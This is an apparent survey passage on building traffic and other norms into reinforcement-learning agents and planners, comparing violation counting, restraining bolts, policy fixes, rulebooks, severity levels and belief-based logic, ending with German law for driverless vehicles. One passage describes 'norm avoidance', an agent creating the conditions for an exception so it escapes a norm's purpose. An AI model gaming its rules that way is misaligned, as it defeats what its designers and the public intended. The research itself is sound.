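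Neufeld describes the measure as an expected count of violations, but it counts steps that contain at least one violation. Suppose an agent can break either three norms in one step or one norm in each of two steps. With a discount factor near 1, the first option adds about 1 to the count and the second about 2, so the agent commits three violations to avoid two. The tie-breaker can't correct this, because it applies only to actions with equal Q_norm and covers only the present step. The count also grows with the duration of a violation, so ten time steps in a bus lane add as much as running ten red lights.

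All norms also have equal weight in the sum. An agent that breaks a parking rule to avoid two later parking violations is probably behaving as its designer would want, but the formula treats it the same as an agent that endangers a pedestrian once to avoid those two violations, which the designer would not want. Neufeld names weighted violations as future work, along with cases where the task is so important that the agent should break a norm to complete it.

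### Norms as temporal formulas

Neufeld's method cannot handle duties that involve order or duration, so other researchers have linked learning to temporal logic instead.

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) assumed that the agent and the authority that restrains it observe different features of the same world. For example, a cleaning robot might register only its position and the dirt around it, while the building's managers care whether anyone is asleep. The authority writes its demands in a temporal logic for finite sequences of events, and the agent earns extra rewards for satisfying those demands.

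The usual way to learn from such a formula is to translate it into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records how much of the formula the agent has fulfilled. The agent treats this record as part of its current state. For a duty to signal before turning, the record might be "has signalled" or "has not signalled yet". Without the record, a policy that depends only on the current state could not learn the rule, because that state would not show whether a turn was lawful.

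In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) adapted the restraining bolt to norms by replacing rewards for compliance with penalties for violations. This change makes sense for contrary-to-duty obligations, because a merchant rewarded for every successful negotiation with bandits would have a reason to look for them. Neufeld (2026) describes the resulting normative restraining bolt as a set of violation conditions in temporal logic combined with numerical punishments. In case studies, it handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties that involve time.

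The punishments go into a sum, though, so their size matters again. According to AIhub, designers have to tune them by trial and error, which is especially awkward when norms conflict. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan then returned to separate objectives in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. They gave each norm its own objective, which led to Ordered Normative Restraining Bolts.

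In 2018, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz developed a method for handling conflicts between temporal norms. Each norm is a formula with a weight, and the program builds automata from the formulas to resolve the conflicts. For example, if making way for an ambulance had more weight than stopping at a red light, the agent would cross the stop line. The program needs the transition probabilities in advance, so it computes a plan instead of learning by trial and error. Neufeld credits the method with handling norm conflicts systematically, which few methods did at the time, but notes that it cannot naturally represent strong permissions and has no counts-as rules.

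Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a deontic logic that Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas developed for agents in Markov decision processes. Its obligations contain formulas with probabilities, such as

P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal)

This formula requires that, with a probability of at least 0.85, the agent reaches the goal and avoids the hazard until then. The task stays in the rewards. The program works as follows:

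1. It finds a starting policy that satisfies the formula, by computing the highest probability of success that any policy can achieve.
2. For each state, it computes the probability of success under the current policy.
3. For each action in that state, it computes the probability of success if the agent takes this action once and then follows the current policy. It discards actions whose probability is below the threshold.
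4. Among the remaining actions, it finds the one with the highest Q-value and adopts it if this raises the policy's value.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no state's action changes.

This procedure can stop too early because it changes one action at a time. On a six-state grid where the agent had to reach a certain cell with probability at least 0.3, the program settled on a policy worth 26.03, while the best policy that satisfied the formula was worth 78.71. Makarova and Abbas therefore let the program occasionally adopt a random permitted action, even if it temporarily lowers the value. With a formula that also required the agent to avoid a hazard, the modified program found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

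They also give a proof that every policy along the way satisfies the formula, but the test in step 3 is too weak to guarantee this. It compares the threshold with the probability of success from the state under review, whereas the formula concerns the probability from the start. Suppose a robot must reach its charger with a probability of at least 0.5. Half the time, it gets stuck on its first move. Otherwise it enters a corridor, from which its current policy always succeeds, so its overall probability is exactly 0.5. In the corridor, a more rewarding action succeeds 60% of the time. Switching to it passes the test, because 0.6 is above 0.5, but the probability from the start falls to 0.3. An engineer who uses the method should recompute the probability from the start before accepting any change.

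The methods differ most in what the designer has to know beforehand.

| Method | Needed in advance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-guided learning with violation counting | norms in defeasible deontic logic; labels for the states | lowest expected number of steps with a violation (discounted), once the Q-values are exact |
| Original restraining bolts | temporal formulas; the features they refer to; rewards | under general conditions, the agent can learn to conform as far as possible |
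| Normative restraining bolts | violation conditions; penalties tuned by trial and error | none that the best policy minimises violations |
| Planning with weighted temporal norms | all transition probabilities; a weight for each norm | highest possible probability of satisfying the formulas |
| Deontically constrained policy improvement | all transition probabilities; a probability threshold | a policy that no single permitted change of action improves; the formula itself needs a separate check |

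Nobody has an exact table of transition probabilities for a car in traffic, which favours the methods that learn from experience. But their guarantees depend on complete learning. In the small Pac-Man game, for example, the norm-trained agent still ate the ghost in some games when it played without the filter.

### What training costs

An agent learns the penalty for a violation by committing it, usually many times. This training therefore belongs in a simulator, and what the agent learns about the norms will be only as accurate as the simulation.

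When the norms change, engineers have to train the agent further, for example by fine-tuning the existing policy on plans that comply with the new norm, whereas with a filter they can load a new rule. Retraining may also fail if the agent's inputs lack a distinction that the new norm makes. Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts in the larger maze and retrained the weighted agent. It still avoided both blue and orange ghosts, because its inputs gave only the number of ghosts nearby. After Neufeld split this number into separate inputs for each colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ghosts per game. The filter had not needed this change, because the prover received the colours directly.

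The trained policy is also hard to inspect, because Q_norm doesn't show which norms are involved. If an engineer suspects that the agent has done something unlawful, the prover can check the action afterwards. If the prover finds no violation, either the suspicion was wrong or the encoded norms are too permissive. If the norms are too permissive, the engineer has to correct them and train the agent again from scratch. If the prover finds a violation, the engineer knows which norm the agent broke but not why it learned to break it.

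Exceptions create another difficulty. In Neufeld's example, a driver speeds to get a dying child to hospital. The duty to save the child overrides the speed limit, so the driver is not punished, which seems right. But an agent that caused such a conflict through its own earlier choices is not punished either, so it has no reason to avoid the conflict next time.

Alcaraz calls the deliberate use of this gap "norm avoidance". The agent satisfies the letter of a norm while defeating its purpose, for instance by creating the conditions for an exception. As a remedy, Alcaraz proposes training additional Q-functions that track whether the agent itself was responsible for suspending the norm, and ranking them above the task reward.

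## Planning ahead with norms while the agent runs

Engineers can combine a filter's quick response to new laws with some of the foresight of a norm-trained agent. They keep the trained policy and add a planner that is given the current norms. While the car is driving, the planner predicts where the car's next few moves would lead.

Adam and Eiter built their emergency planner on this idea. It takes over when somebody notices that the agent is breaking a norm, and it keeps the agent in service until engineers have trained a new policy.

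### Policy fixes

Adam and Eiter explain the method with a game called Gardener. The player moves one cell at a time through a grid with walls and tries to reach a target cell quickly. Some cells contain plants, which don't move, or frogs, which move one cell in any direction at each time step. A player who steps onto a plant or a frog kills it. The policy has learned only to reach the target, so it steps on any plants or frogs in its way. Adam and Eiter then add the norm "do not kill".

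A policy fix is a replacement for the old policy. Its definition has three parts:

1. For each possible policy, add up the penalties for all future violations in the worst case, which means under the most harmful behaviour of the surroundings that the model allows.
2. Keep the policies with the lowest worst-case total.
3. Among these, choose the one whose actions rank highest in the Q-values of the old policy.

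If the lowest total is zero, the fix is strict. The third part is there because the Q-values contain everything the agent has learned about its task, so staying close to them should preserve most of the reward.

Suppose a frog sits two cells east of the player. If the player steps east and the frog hops west, they land on the same cell. A frog that moves at random hops west only one time in four, but in a worst-case evaluation the step east counts as a kill. A step north has a worst-case penalty of zero, because the frog can't reach that cell in one hop.

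Finding a plan of unlimited length that works however the environment behaves can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Adam and Eiter therefore plan only k steps ahead, where k is called the horizon. The result, a k-policy fix, is a sequence of at most k actions. The agent carries out the first action, observes what happened and computes a new plan.

Each plan can be too pessimistic because it is a fixed sequence of moves. Suppose a pedestrian in front of a car is about to step left or right. A driver can wait to see which and then pass on the other side, but no fixed sequence would get the car past safely in both cases. Replanning at every step largely solves this, since the car can wait now and make a better plan once the pedestrian has moved.

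### How the solver finds a plan

The planner is an answer set program in two parts. The generating part picks one action for each of the next k steps and derives where the player will be after each action. It can deal with plants directly because they don't move. Stepping on a plant incurs a penalty, and avoiding this penalty takes priority over following the old policy.

The checking part has to establish that the plan is safe against every move the frogs could make. If the programmer left the frogs' moves open in the same way as the player's, the solver could return a plan in which every frog happens to hop out of the way. Over six steps, one frog has up to 4,096 possible routes, and two frogs have up to nearly 17 million combinations of routes.

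Adam and Eiter use a method called saturation to avoid listing these combinations one by one. They write the rules so that every frog route that leaves the plan lawful leads to the same very large set of conclusions. An answer set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set satisfies the rules. If any frog route ends in a kill, it produces such a smaller set, and the solver rejects the plan.

When no plan is completely safe, the program can mark some time steps as ones where a violation may happen, check only the others, and minimise the number of marked steps. This gives the agent a plan even in a normative deadlock.

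The program also saves time by processing only a window around the player, for instance all cells within a radius of three, and by storing columns and rows separately. To compare the positions of a player and a frog on a 100 by 100 grid, a simple encoding needs 100 million rules for each time step. Storing them separately reduces this to 10,000 rules for the columns and 10,000 for the rows.

### What the experiments found

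The hardest Gardener tests used random grids of 100 by 100 cells, with walls in a quarter of the cells. One set of grids had 1,000 plants and no frogs, and the other had 250 of each. The table shows the average number of kills per run and the average computing time per step.

| Window radius | Horizon k | Kills, plants only | Time | Kills, plants and frogs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no planner | – | 11.2 | 0 ms | 6.80 | 47 ms |
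| 3 | 1 | 6.0 | 179 ms | 3.26 | 284 ms |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 198 ms | 1.74 | 469 ms |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 283 ms | 1.50 | 1,438 ms |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 283 ms | 1.66 | 1,424 ms |
| 5 | 6 | 2.7 | 411 ms | 1.68 | 6,528 ms |

Adam and Eiter note that their planner amounts to Neufeld's supervisor when its horizon is one step. The second row therefore shows roughly what a filter achieves, and the rows below it show the effect of looking further ahead. On the grids without frogs, combining the longest horizon with the larger window prevented more than half of the kills that remained with a one-step horizon.

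With frogs, nearly all the benefit came from the first four steps. Going from the third row to the last made each decision take 14 times as long and saved almost no additional lives. The slowest setting took 6.5 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 90 metres. It also took 55 seconds to start up.

The window limits the planner as well. A player and a frog can approach each other by two cells per step, so a frog just outside a window of radius three can reach the player after about two steps. Plants don't approach, but a six-step plan can take the player outside that window and into plants the program has not considered. This may be why raising the horizon from four to six steps made no difference on the plant grids with the small window but helped with the larger one.

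The agent does not have to replan at every step. When it carried out two steps of each plan before replanning, computing time halved and the number of kills hardly changed. For example, with frogs, a radius of three and a horizon of six, it killed 1.46 plants and frogs per run and needed 727 milliseconds per step.

A planner that only minimises violations and then follows the old Q-values can still move back and forth or stand still on the two-way private-road map. To prevent this in Gardener, Adam and Eiter penalised plans that return to an earlier state, added a reward for reaching the target, and gave the old policy's preferences more weight when the player revisited a cell. They also used a version of the policy fix that weighs reward against violations, because an agent that requires a strict fix gets stuck when none exists. They set the penalty for a kill higher than the reward for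 any action.

In Pac-Man, the planner was much faster, at no more than 54 milliseconds per plan on average. The largest maze measured 28 by 27 cells and had four ghosts. Over 1,000 games under the vegan norm, with a window radius of five, the results were:

| Horizon k | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no planner | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 78% | 2,023 |
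| 4 | 0.05 | 85% | 2,156 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |

Planning one step ahead prevented 96% of the violations. Planning further ahead mainly helped Pac-Man win, and with six steps Pac-Man won more often than when the policy ran without any norms. Adam and Eiter don't explain this, but one possible reason is that avoiding scared ghosts also keeps Pac-Man away from ghosts about to become dangerous again.

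The third experiment used a network router that stores copies of popular data. One norm forbade it to keep news items for more than 10 time steps, and another forbade it to delete government content less than 20 time steps old. The router's existing policy deleted whatever had gone unused the longest. With a three-step planner, violations of the news norm fell by at least 80% in all five scenarios, in one case from 2,352 to 128. Violations of the government norm fell to zero in four scenarios. In the fifth they fell only from 95 to 88, because so much government content arrived that the router could not store it all. The planner made the router less successful at serving requests from its store in only one scenario.

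### Choosing the horizon

A planner with a horizon of k steps can't detect a trap k + 1 steps away. The one-way version of the constructed road example, in which the car may not wait, illustrates this. Each stretch of road counts as one step. The car can drive from S to a and from a to b, but from b it can only trespass or reverse illegally.

With k = 2, neither the plan "drive to a, then to b" nor the public route contains a violation, so the old Q-values break the tie and the car drives to a. When the car plans two steps ahead from a, it finds the coming violation but can no longer avoid it. With k = 3, every plan through a includes a violation, so the car takes the public route.

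The designer can work out the necessary horizon from the map. Let n be the number of steps from the last junction with a lawful alternative to the end of the longest one-way stretch without a lawful exit. If the agent carries out i steps of each plan before it replans, it needs

k ≥ n + i

In the example, n is 2 and i is 1, so k must be at least 3. A one-way street of 120 metres, planned in steps of 10 metres, requires a horizon of 13, or 14 if the car replans at every second step. The longest horizon in Adam and Eiter's experiments was 6. A designer could instead have the car plan from junction to junction, so that the whole street takes only one or two steps, and leave steering to other software.

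This rule has limits. If steps are units of time, a queue of traffic increases the number of steps needed to get through the street. Some traps also move, as ghosts do, and a map doesn't show their size. If the car may lawfully wait at b, the planner won't find a violation, however long its horizon. Only a reward for reaching the goal can then keep the car out of the street, and the horizon has to be long enough to include the goal. A shield has no such horizon, but engineers have to recompute it for every new norm.

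### Teaching the plans to the policy

Running a solver at every step makes sense as a stopgap. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) instead use the planner's norm-compliant plans as demonstrations to fine-tune the existing policy, which is a neural network rather than a table of Q-values. They want the policy itself to learn the new norm, so that the agent relies less and less on the solver.

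*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) identifies two restrictions on both policy fixes and this extension. Both methods need an abstract model of the environment, and they handle only maintenance obligations, which require something to hold at every moment. They can handle "Do not kill", for example, but not "Pay the fine within 30 days", because a person who hasn't paid on day 10 has done nothing wrong.

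The need for a model is the more serious restriction for a car, because a plan is only as good as its predictions. Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, tested planning with an incomplete model. An agent crossed a slippery frozen lake with holes in the ice while a second figure moved about. The agent planned with an answer set program during training, but the program assumed that every move would succeed and had no information about where the second figure would go. With planning, the agent learned faster and mastered norms about stationary things, but it had trouble with norms about the moving figure and with contrary-to-duty obligations, such as a duty to go straight on after entering the figure's cell. Penalties during training improved compliance but risked slow learning or a poor final policy. Schmitt suggests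 combining them with planning.

### Earlier norm-aware planners

Researchers built norms into planners well before they tried to repair learned policies. In *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, Panagiotidi (2014) translated norms into temporal logic formulas and then into restrictions on the sequences of actions that a planner may produce. One implementation used a planner that accepts constraints on the whole path to a goal, and a second rewrote the norms as part of the planner's description of the world. Panagiotidi tested the approach on a scenario based on traffic law and also connected the planner to 2APL, a programming language for agents with explicit beliefs and goals.

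Such an agent has no trained policy. It works out each plan from its goal, so it never has to reconcile the norms with outdated Q-values. But it also can't fall back on past training when the planning horizon is short or the model leaves something out.

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents*, extended this line of work to agents with several goals, which may conflict with one another and with the norms. Their program, also written in answer set programming, generates every plan that achieves at least one goal and gives each a score:

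utility = value of the goals achieved − cost of the norms violated

In one example, a software agent advises rescuers after an earthquake. Running a hospital adds 25 to a plan's utility, and organising a camp for survivors adds 18. Building a shelter too soon after a tremor subtracts 5, and failing to stop the water supply promptly after someone detects poison in it subtracts 10. The agent recommends a plan with the highest utility, even if that plan breaks a norm. If circumstances change, the agent plans again from the current state with the current goals and norms.

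The figures are illustrative, but the agent's recommendation depends heavily on them. Suppose the rescuers find poison in the water, and stopping the supply would make it impossible to run the hospital. A plan that stops the water and organises the camp is worth 18. A plan that keeps the poisoned water flowing, runs the hospital and organises the camp is worth 25 + 18 − 10 = 33, so the agent recommends it. Adam and Eiter's basic definition rules out such trades, because it compares the task value of two plans only if their penalties are equal. Setting penalties so that a planner breaks the right norm is a separate problem.

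### Agents that look ahead only in part

Planning for every norm at once takes a lot of computation, and some designs look ahead for only some of them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated agents that pick apples beside a river and learn the local norms by watching one another. The agents take prohibitions into account from the start, for instance by planning routes that don't involve picking apples on other agents' land. They don't consider the future effects of obligations until one is triggered, when they drop their other plans and work out how to fulfil it.

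When the river becomes more than 30% polluted, one obligation requires agents in the cleaner role to clean it within 20 steps. A cleaner that is 25 steps away at that moment will break the norm, however well it plans from then on. A cleaner that anticipated the obligation would have stayed closer to the river as the pollution rose.

The agents also fulfil obligations in the order they arise. Suppose one duty takes 15 steps and is due within 30, and just afterwards a second arises that takes 10 steps and is due within 20. An agent that starts with the first duty finishes the second after 25 steps, which is too late, although it could have met both deadlines by doing the second duty first. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan chose this simplification because planning for many lasting obligations together is hard, and their main interest was in how agents learn norms.

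*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes a "deontic agent" with even less foresight. A planner first breaks the task into a list of actions, ignoring the norms. Before each action, the agent checks whether an alternative would lead to a state that is better under the norms. If so, it replaces that one action without replanning the rest.

The experiment tested five agents in 1,000 simulated rescue missions on a 20 by 20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, each 4 by 4 cells. Each agent had to reach one assigned victim within 45 time units, and entering a hazard zone broke a norm. All five used the same planner and differed only in whether and how they changed its list of actions. The "amoral" agent carried out the list unchanged. The "utilitarian-deontic" agent also picked up other victims nearby if this broke no norm and improved the expected result. The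 "dutiful" agent did the same, but only after checking that it could still reach its assigned victim in time.

| Agent | Assigned victim rescued, hazards slow the vehicle | Assigned victim rescued, hazards don't slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

In the first condition, each move into a hazard zone took six time units instead of one. The deontic agent did better in this condition because avoiding the zones saved time. A planner that knew about the delay would have avoided them without any norm. In the second condition, the deontic agent did almost 19 percentage points worse because it obeyed the norm. It never broke the norm in either condition.

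None of the five agents planned with the norms from the start, so the results can't show that swapping single actions works as well as planning. The hazard zones covered up to a fifth of the grid. If the program placed the victims at random, nearly a fifth of them would have been inside a zone, where no agent could reach them lawfully. That would account for most of the deontic agent's failures, and a better planner could not have prevented them. The zones were also compact blocks that a vehicle can easily go around, so a long one-way street would be a harder test.

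The comparison between the dutiful and the utilitarian-deontic agent is more informative about foresight, because the dutiful agent's extra check covers more than the next action. When hazards didn't slow the vehicle, the dutiful agent rescued its assigned victim in 81.1% of missions, compared with 50.7% for the utilitarian-deontic agent. It also rescued more people overall, 1.54 per mission against 1.36. Part of the difference may come from another rule, which allowed the dutiful agent only one extra rescue per mission.

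## Choosing an action when every option breaks a rule

Planning ahead makes normative deadlocks rarer, but other road users can still cause one. Suppose a driverless car turns into a street with a double yellow line down the middle, and the delivery van in front of it stops to unload. The law forbids the car to cross the line or to obstruct traffic, and a queue is forming behind it. The planner could not have avoided this, because the van was still moving when the car chose the street.

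*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, quotes Chris Ludwick, a product director at the driverless taxi company Waymo, as saying that "road rules can even conflict with each other". He gave the example of a stopped delivery truck, which a human would go around even if that meant crossing the double line. Waymo's cars now do the same. The article doesn't explain how the software chooses between conflicting rules.

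### Four ways to compare breaches

The simplest method is to count breaches and choose the action with the fewest, as Neufeld's later supervisor does. A designer can also give each breach a weight and minimise the total. A strict ranking puts the norms in order of importance, and a lower norm matters only if the options tie on every norm above it. A partial ranking leaves some pairs of norms without an order.

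The methods give different answers about the van, as the following example with invented numbers shows. The car can predict how long the van will stay. Each minute of obstruction counts as one breach, and so does crossing the line. In the last case, the van is just before a blind bend, so passing it would also endanger oncoming traffic. The weights are 20 for endangering someone, 5 for crossing the line and 1 for each minute of obstruction. The strict ranking puts the norms in the same order. The partial ranking puts endangerment above the other two norms but doesn't rank those two against each other.

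| Case | Weight of waiting | Weight of passing | Count | Weights | Strict ranking | Partial ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, van leaves after 3 minutes | 3 | 5 | pass | wait | wait | either |
| Clear road, van leaves after 30 minutes | 30 | 5 | pass | pass | wait | either |
| Blind bend, van leaves after 30 minutes | 30 | 25 | pass | pass | wait | wait |

Counting breaches gives the same answer in all three cases only because of how the drafter divided the wait into breaches. If the whole wait had counted as one breach, waiting and passing would tie on the clear road, and at the bend waiting would involve one breach and passing two.

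With weights, the car passes on the clear road once the expected wait exceeds 5 minutes, which seems reasonable. At the bend it passes once the wait exceeds 25 minutes, so half an hour of inconvenience outweighs a danger to someone's life. Raising the weight of endangerment to 100 only moves the threshold to 105 minutes. The designer can choose a weight that rules out this trade only if they know how large the smaller breaches can become. For example, if no obstruction lasts more than an hour, any weight above 55 is enough.

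A strict ranking rules out the trade without any such calculation. But it also makes the car wait half an hour beside an empty lane, or all night if the van has broken down. If the designer instead ranked the rule against obstructing traffic above the rule against crossing the line, the car would cross the line to avoid delaying the traffic behind by even a few seconds.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) develops a form of partial ranking for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, for instance in minutes of obstruction or metres over the line. One outcome is better than another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it does better. At the bend,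 waiting is better because it does worse on obstruction but better on endangerment, which has priority. On the clear road, waiting does better on the line rule but worse on the obstruction rule. Neither rule has priority over the other, so the rulebook ranks neither option above the other.

The rulebook can still eliminate some options. If the car could pass the van by going either half a metre or a full metre over the line, the half-metre pass would be better, so the car could discard the other. It then has to choose between waiting and the narrower pass using something outside the rulebook, such as travel time.

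The order of these steps matters. Suppose the narrow pass takes 20 seconds, the wide pass takes 10, and the van will leave in 15. A program that compares options in pairs, using travel time when the rulebook doesn't rank them, produces a cycle: the narrow pass beats the wide one under the rulebook, the wide pass beats waiting on time, and waiting beats the narrow pass on time. If the program first removes every option that loses to another under the rulebook, only the narrow pass and waiting remain, and the car waits because that is faster.

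Designers can leave two norms unordered when no lawmaker has set a priority between them, rather than invent one. Whoever reviews the design can then put the unordered pairs to the lawyers as questions.

### Severity over a whole plan

A planner has to compare sequences of events that contain several violations of differing severity. In *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning*, Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum developed a method for this and tested it on a simulated harbour. In the simulation, a drone must watch a restricted area, and if it doesn't, a helicopter must. Someone must intercept any unauthorised boat, and if no one does, someone must report it. The drone should also keep its location secret.

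Failing to intercept a boat, or to report one, is the most serious breach, followed by leaving the area unwatched by any drone or helicopter. Suppose the drone leaves its post to intercept a boat while the helicopter keeps watch. This breaks two minor norms, because the drone is no longer watching and has revealed its location. If the drone stays on watch and the team only reports the boat, the team breaks one norm, the duty to intercept. Reporting breaks fewer norms, but intercepting is better under the severity order because the norms it breaks are less serious.

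The planner works in three steps:

1. It compares every pair of possible situations, using a condition much like the one for rulebooks.
2. It sorts the situations into levels. Level 1 contains those that no other situation beats, level 2 those that only level 1 situations beat, and so on. In the harbour there are 15 levels. The drone's interception is at level 3 and the mere report at level 6.
3. It looks for a plan that minimises the expected number of time steps at the worst level, then at the next worst, and so on.

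It would be simpler to use the levels as penalties and add them up, but Gasparini and colleagues show where this goes wrong:

| Course of events | Levels of its three steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6, 1 | 8 |
| B | 4, 4, 1 | 9 |
| C | 4, 3, 3 | 10 |

Course A has the lowest sum, although it contains by far the most serious breach. Gasparini and colleagues call such results "additive fallacies". Their own comparison reverses the order. It ranks A worst and C best, because C never reaches level 6 and reaches level 4 only once.

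This method gives a sensible result in all three van cases when each step lasts one minute. Crossing the line and obstructing traffic are not ranked against each other, so the method puts both at level 2. The planner then compares the number of steps. Passing takes one step and waiting takes 3 or 30, so the car passes on the clear road. At the bend, passing would involve a violation at a worse level, so the car waits. But the sorting treats the two unranked violations as equally grave, which the designers may not have intended.

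Chance events cause more trouble, because under a strict order of levels even a tiny risk of the worst breach outweighs any number of lesser ones. Overtaking always carries some risk of a collision, so a planner that estimates this risk accurately might wait behind the van even on a clear road, much as the norm-trained agent in the large Pac-Man maze stayed at its starting position. A tolerance threshold would help here too, but somebody has to choose and justify it.

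Planning for a team is also slow. In the hardest test, with three agents and three unauthorised boats, two shortcuts together cut the average planning time by 57% with no significant loss of quality. One focuses planning on the situations most likely to lead to grave breaches. With the other, the planner works through the levels of severity from the worst down and stops improving the plan at the first level where some breaches remain, so it does no more to avoid lesser ones.

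### Penalty points for plans

In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) use penalty points as weights. Their planner, written in answer set programming, is meant for agents that may have to break a rule to achieve something important, such as a rescue. An earlier version by Harders and Inclezan had a "risky" mode that ignored the rules and chose the shortest plan.

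In their traffic example, a car has to drive across a small town. It can do so in four moves in several ways, so the old risky mode treats the following plans as equal. On the new scale of one to three points per breach, they come out as follows:

| Plan | Breaches | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails to stop for pedestrians; possibly runs a red light | 3 or 6 |
| 2 | enters a "Do not enter" street; drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45 | 6 |
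| 3 | enters the same street; keeps to the speed limit | 3 |

The points correctly put plan 3 ahead of plan 2. But if the light is green, plan 1 also has 3 points, so the totals give the planner no reason to avoid driving through the pedestrians. Three minor speeding offences at one point each would have the same total. Tummala and Inclezan chose the three-point scale only as an illustration, and they later refine the penalties for pedestrians and school buses. In their experiments, the planner chose a suitable speed and avoided actions that could harm people. It also lists the rules a plan breaks and the points for each, so a reviewer can at least see where a bad total came from.

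They expect experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set the real penalties. Those experts would need to check sums of penalties as well as single ones, because the sums determine what the car does.

### When the agent is unsure of the facts

So far, the car has known whether passing the van would endanger anyone. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) adds the agent's beliefs to the comparison ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). In its example, an emergency vehicle approaches a car from behind. The car has a duty of weight 1 to move right, but if a cyclist is there, it also has a duty of weight 2 not to move right. The car has no information about whether a cyclist is there.

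| Action | Weight if there is a cyclist | Weight if there is none | Worst case the car can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Given the car's beliefs, the best choice is to stay, because Engesser and Ciabattoni judge each action by its worst possible case. Given the facts, the best choice depends on whether there is a cyclist. An investigator who later finds that the lane was empty can therefore conclude that the car should have moved, even though staying was the right choice given its beliefs.

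Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because their logic doesn't represent how likely each possibility is. This makes the car very cautious. If the car were given a probability that the cyclist is there and minimised the average weight, it would move right whenever that probability was below one half. Neither rule is obviously acceptable with these weights, since few people would want a car to swerve when there is a 40% chance of a cyclist in its path. Giving the cyclist a much larger weight would make the averaging rule more cautious.

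The difference between belief and fact no longer matters if the drafter writes the norms in terms of what the car believes. The duty becomes "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist", and the prohibition becomes "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". When the car cannot rule out a cyclist, moving right breaks the prohibition but staying breaks no norm, so the norms no longer conflict.

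In general, Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the best choice by belief is also the best by fact under these conditions:

- Every decision open to the agent is logically possible given the facts, norms and beliefs.
- The agent's beliefs and its decision settle which norms exist, whether they apply and whether the agent fulfils them.
- Whatever the agent believes about the fixed facts is true. It may have no opinion on some of them.

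The result depends on the rewording. If there is no cyclist, the ambulance is still stuck behind a car that could have moved, but the car has not breached the reworded norms. A statute that requires drivers to make way may not include the condition "if you can rule out a cyclist", and an engineer who adds it has made a legal judgement.

Under the first two conditions, a program can also translate the search for the best choice by belief into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem. A solution must satisfy every hard constraint but may break soft ones, which carry weights like the weak constraints of answer set programming. Here the hard constraints describe the possible decisions and when each norm is broken, and each norm has one soft constraint against breaking it. The translation takes polynomial time, but solving the resulting problem can take much longer. Engesser and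 Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation, so nobody knows whether it is fast enough for a moving car.

### Stopping is also a choice

Stopping is one of the options under comparison, so engineers can't avoid these comparisons by having the car stop whenever it finds no lawful way forward. Stopping behind the van breaks the duty not to obstruct traffic, and stopping in front of an ambulance breaks the duty to make way. If no norm in the rulebook covers standing still, the program will always treat stopping as breaking no rule. Several robotaxi fleets have had trouble with cars that stall in traffic.

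German law nevertheless begins with a stop. The provisions date from 2021, and the Library of Congress (2021) notes that the explanatory memorandum gave driverless shuttle buses and goods transport as examples. The current text of the Road Traffic Act, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz publishes as the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), includes amendments up to May 2026. If a driverless vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, the Act provides for these steps:

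1. The vehicle puts itself into a "minimal-risk state". It comes to a standstill in the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights.
2. It proposes manoeuvres that would allow it to continue and sends data about the situation to its technical supervisor.
3. The technical supervisor, who must be a human being, assesses the proposal. If the data are sufficient and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic safety, the supervisor has to release it.

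The vehicle behind the van would therefore stop, propose crossing the line, and wait for permission. The supervisor has to respond to these requests but doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. Supervisors can also specify a manoeuvre in some situations, but the vehicle must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

In effect, the vehicle ranks the traffic rules strictly above the duty to keep moving, and a human decides on exceptions. The Act also requires the vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable. If every option endangers human life, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

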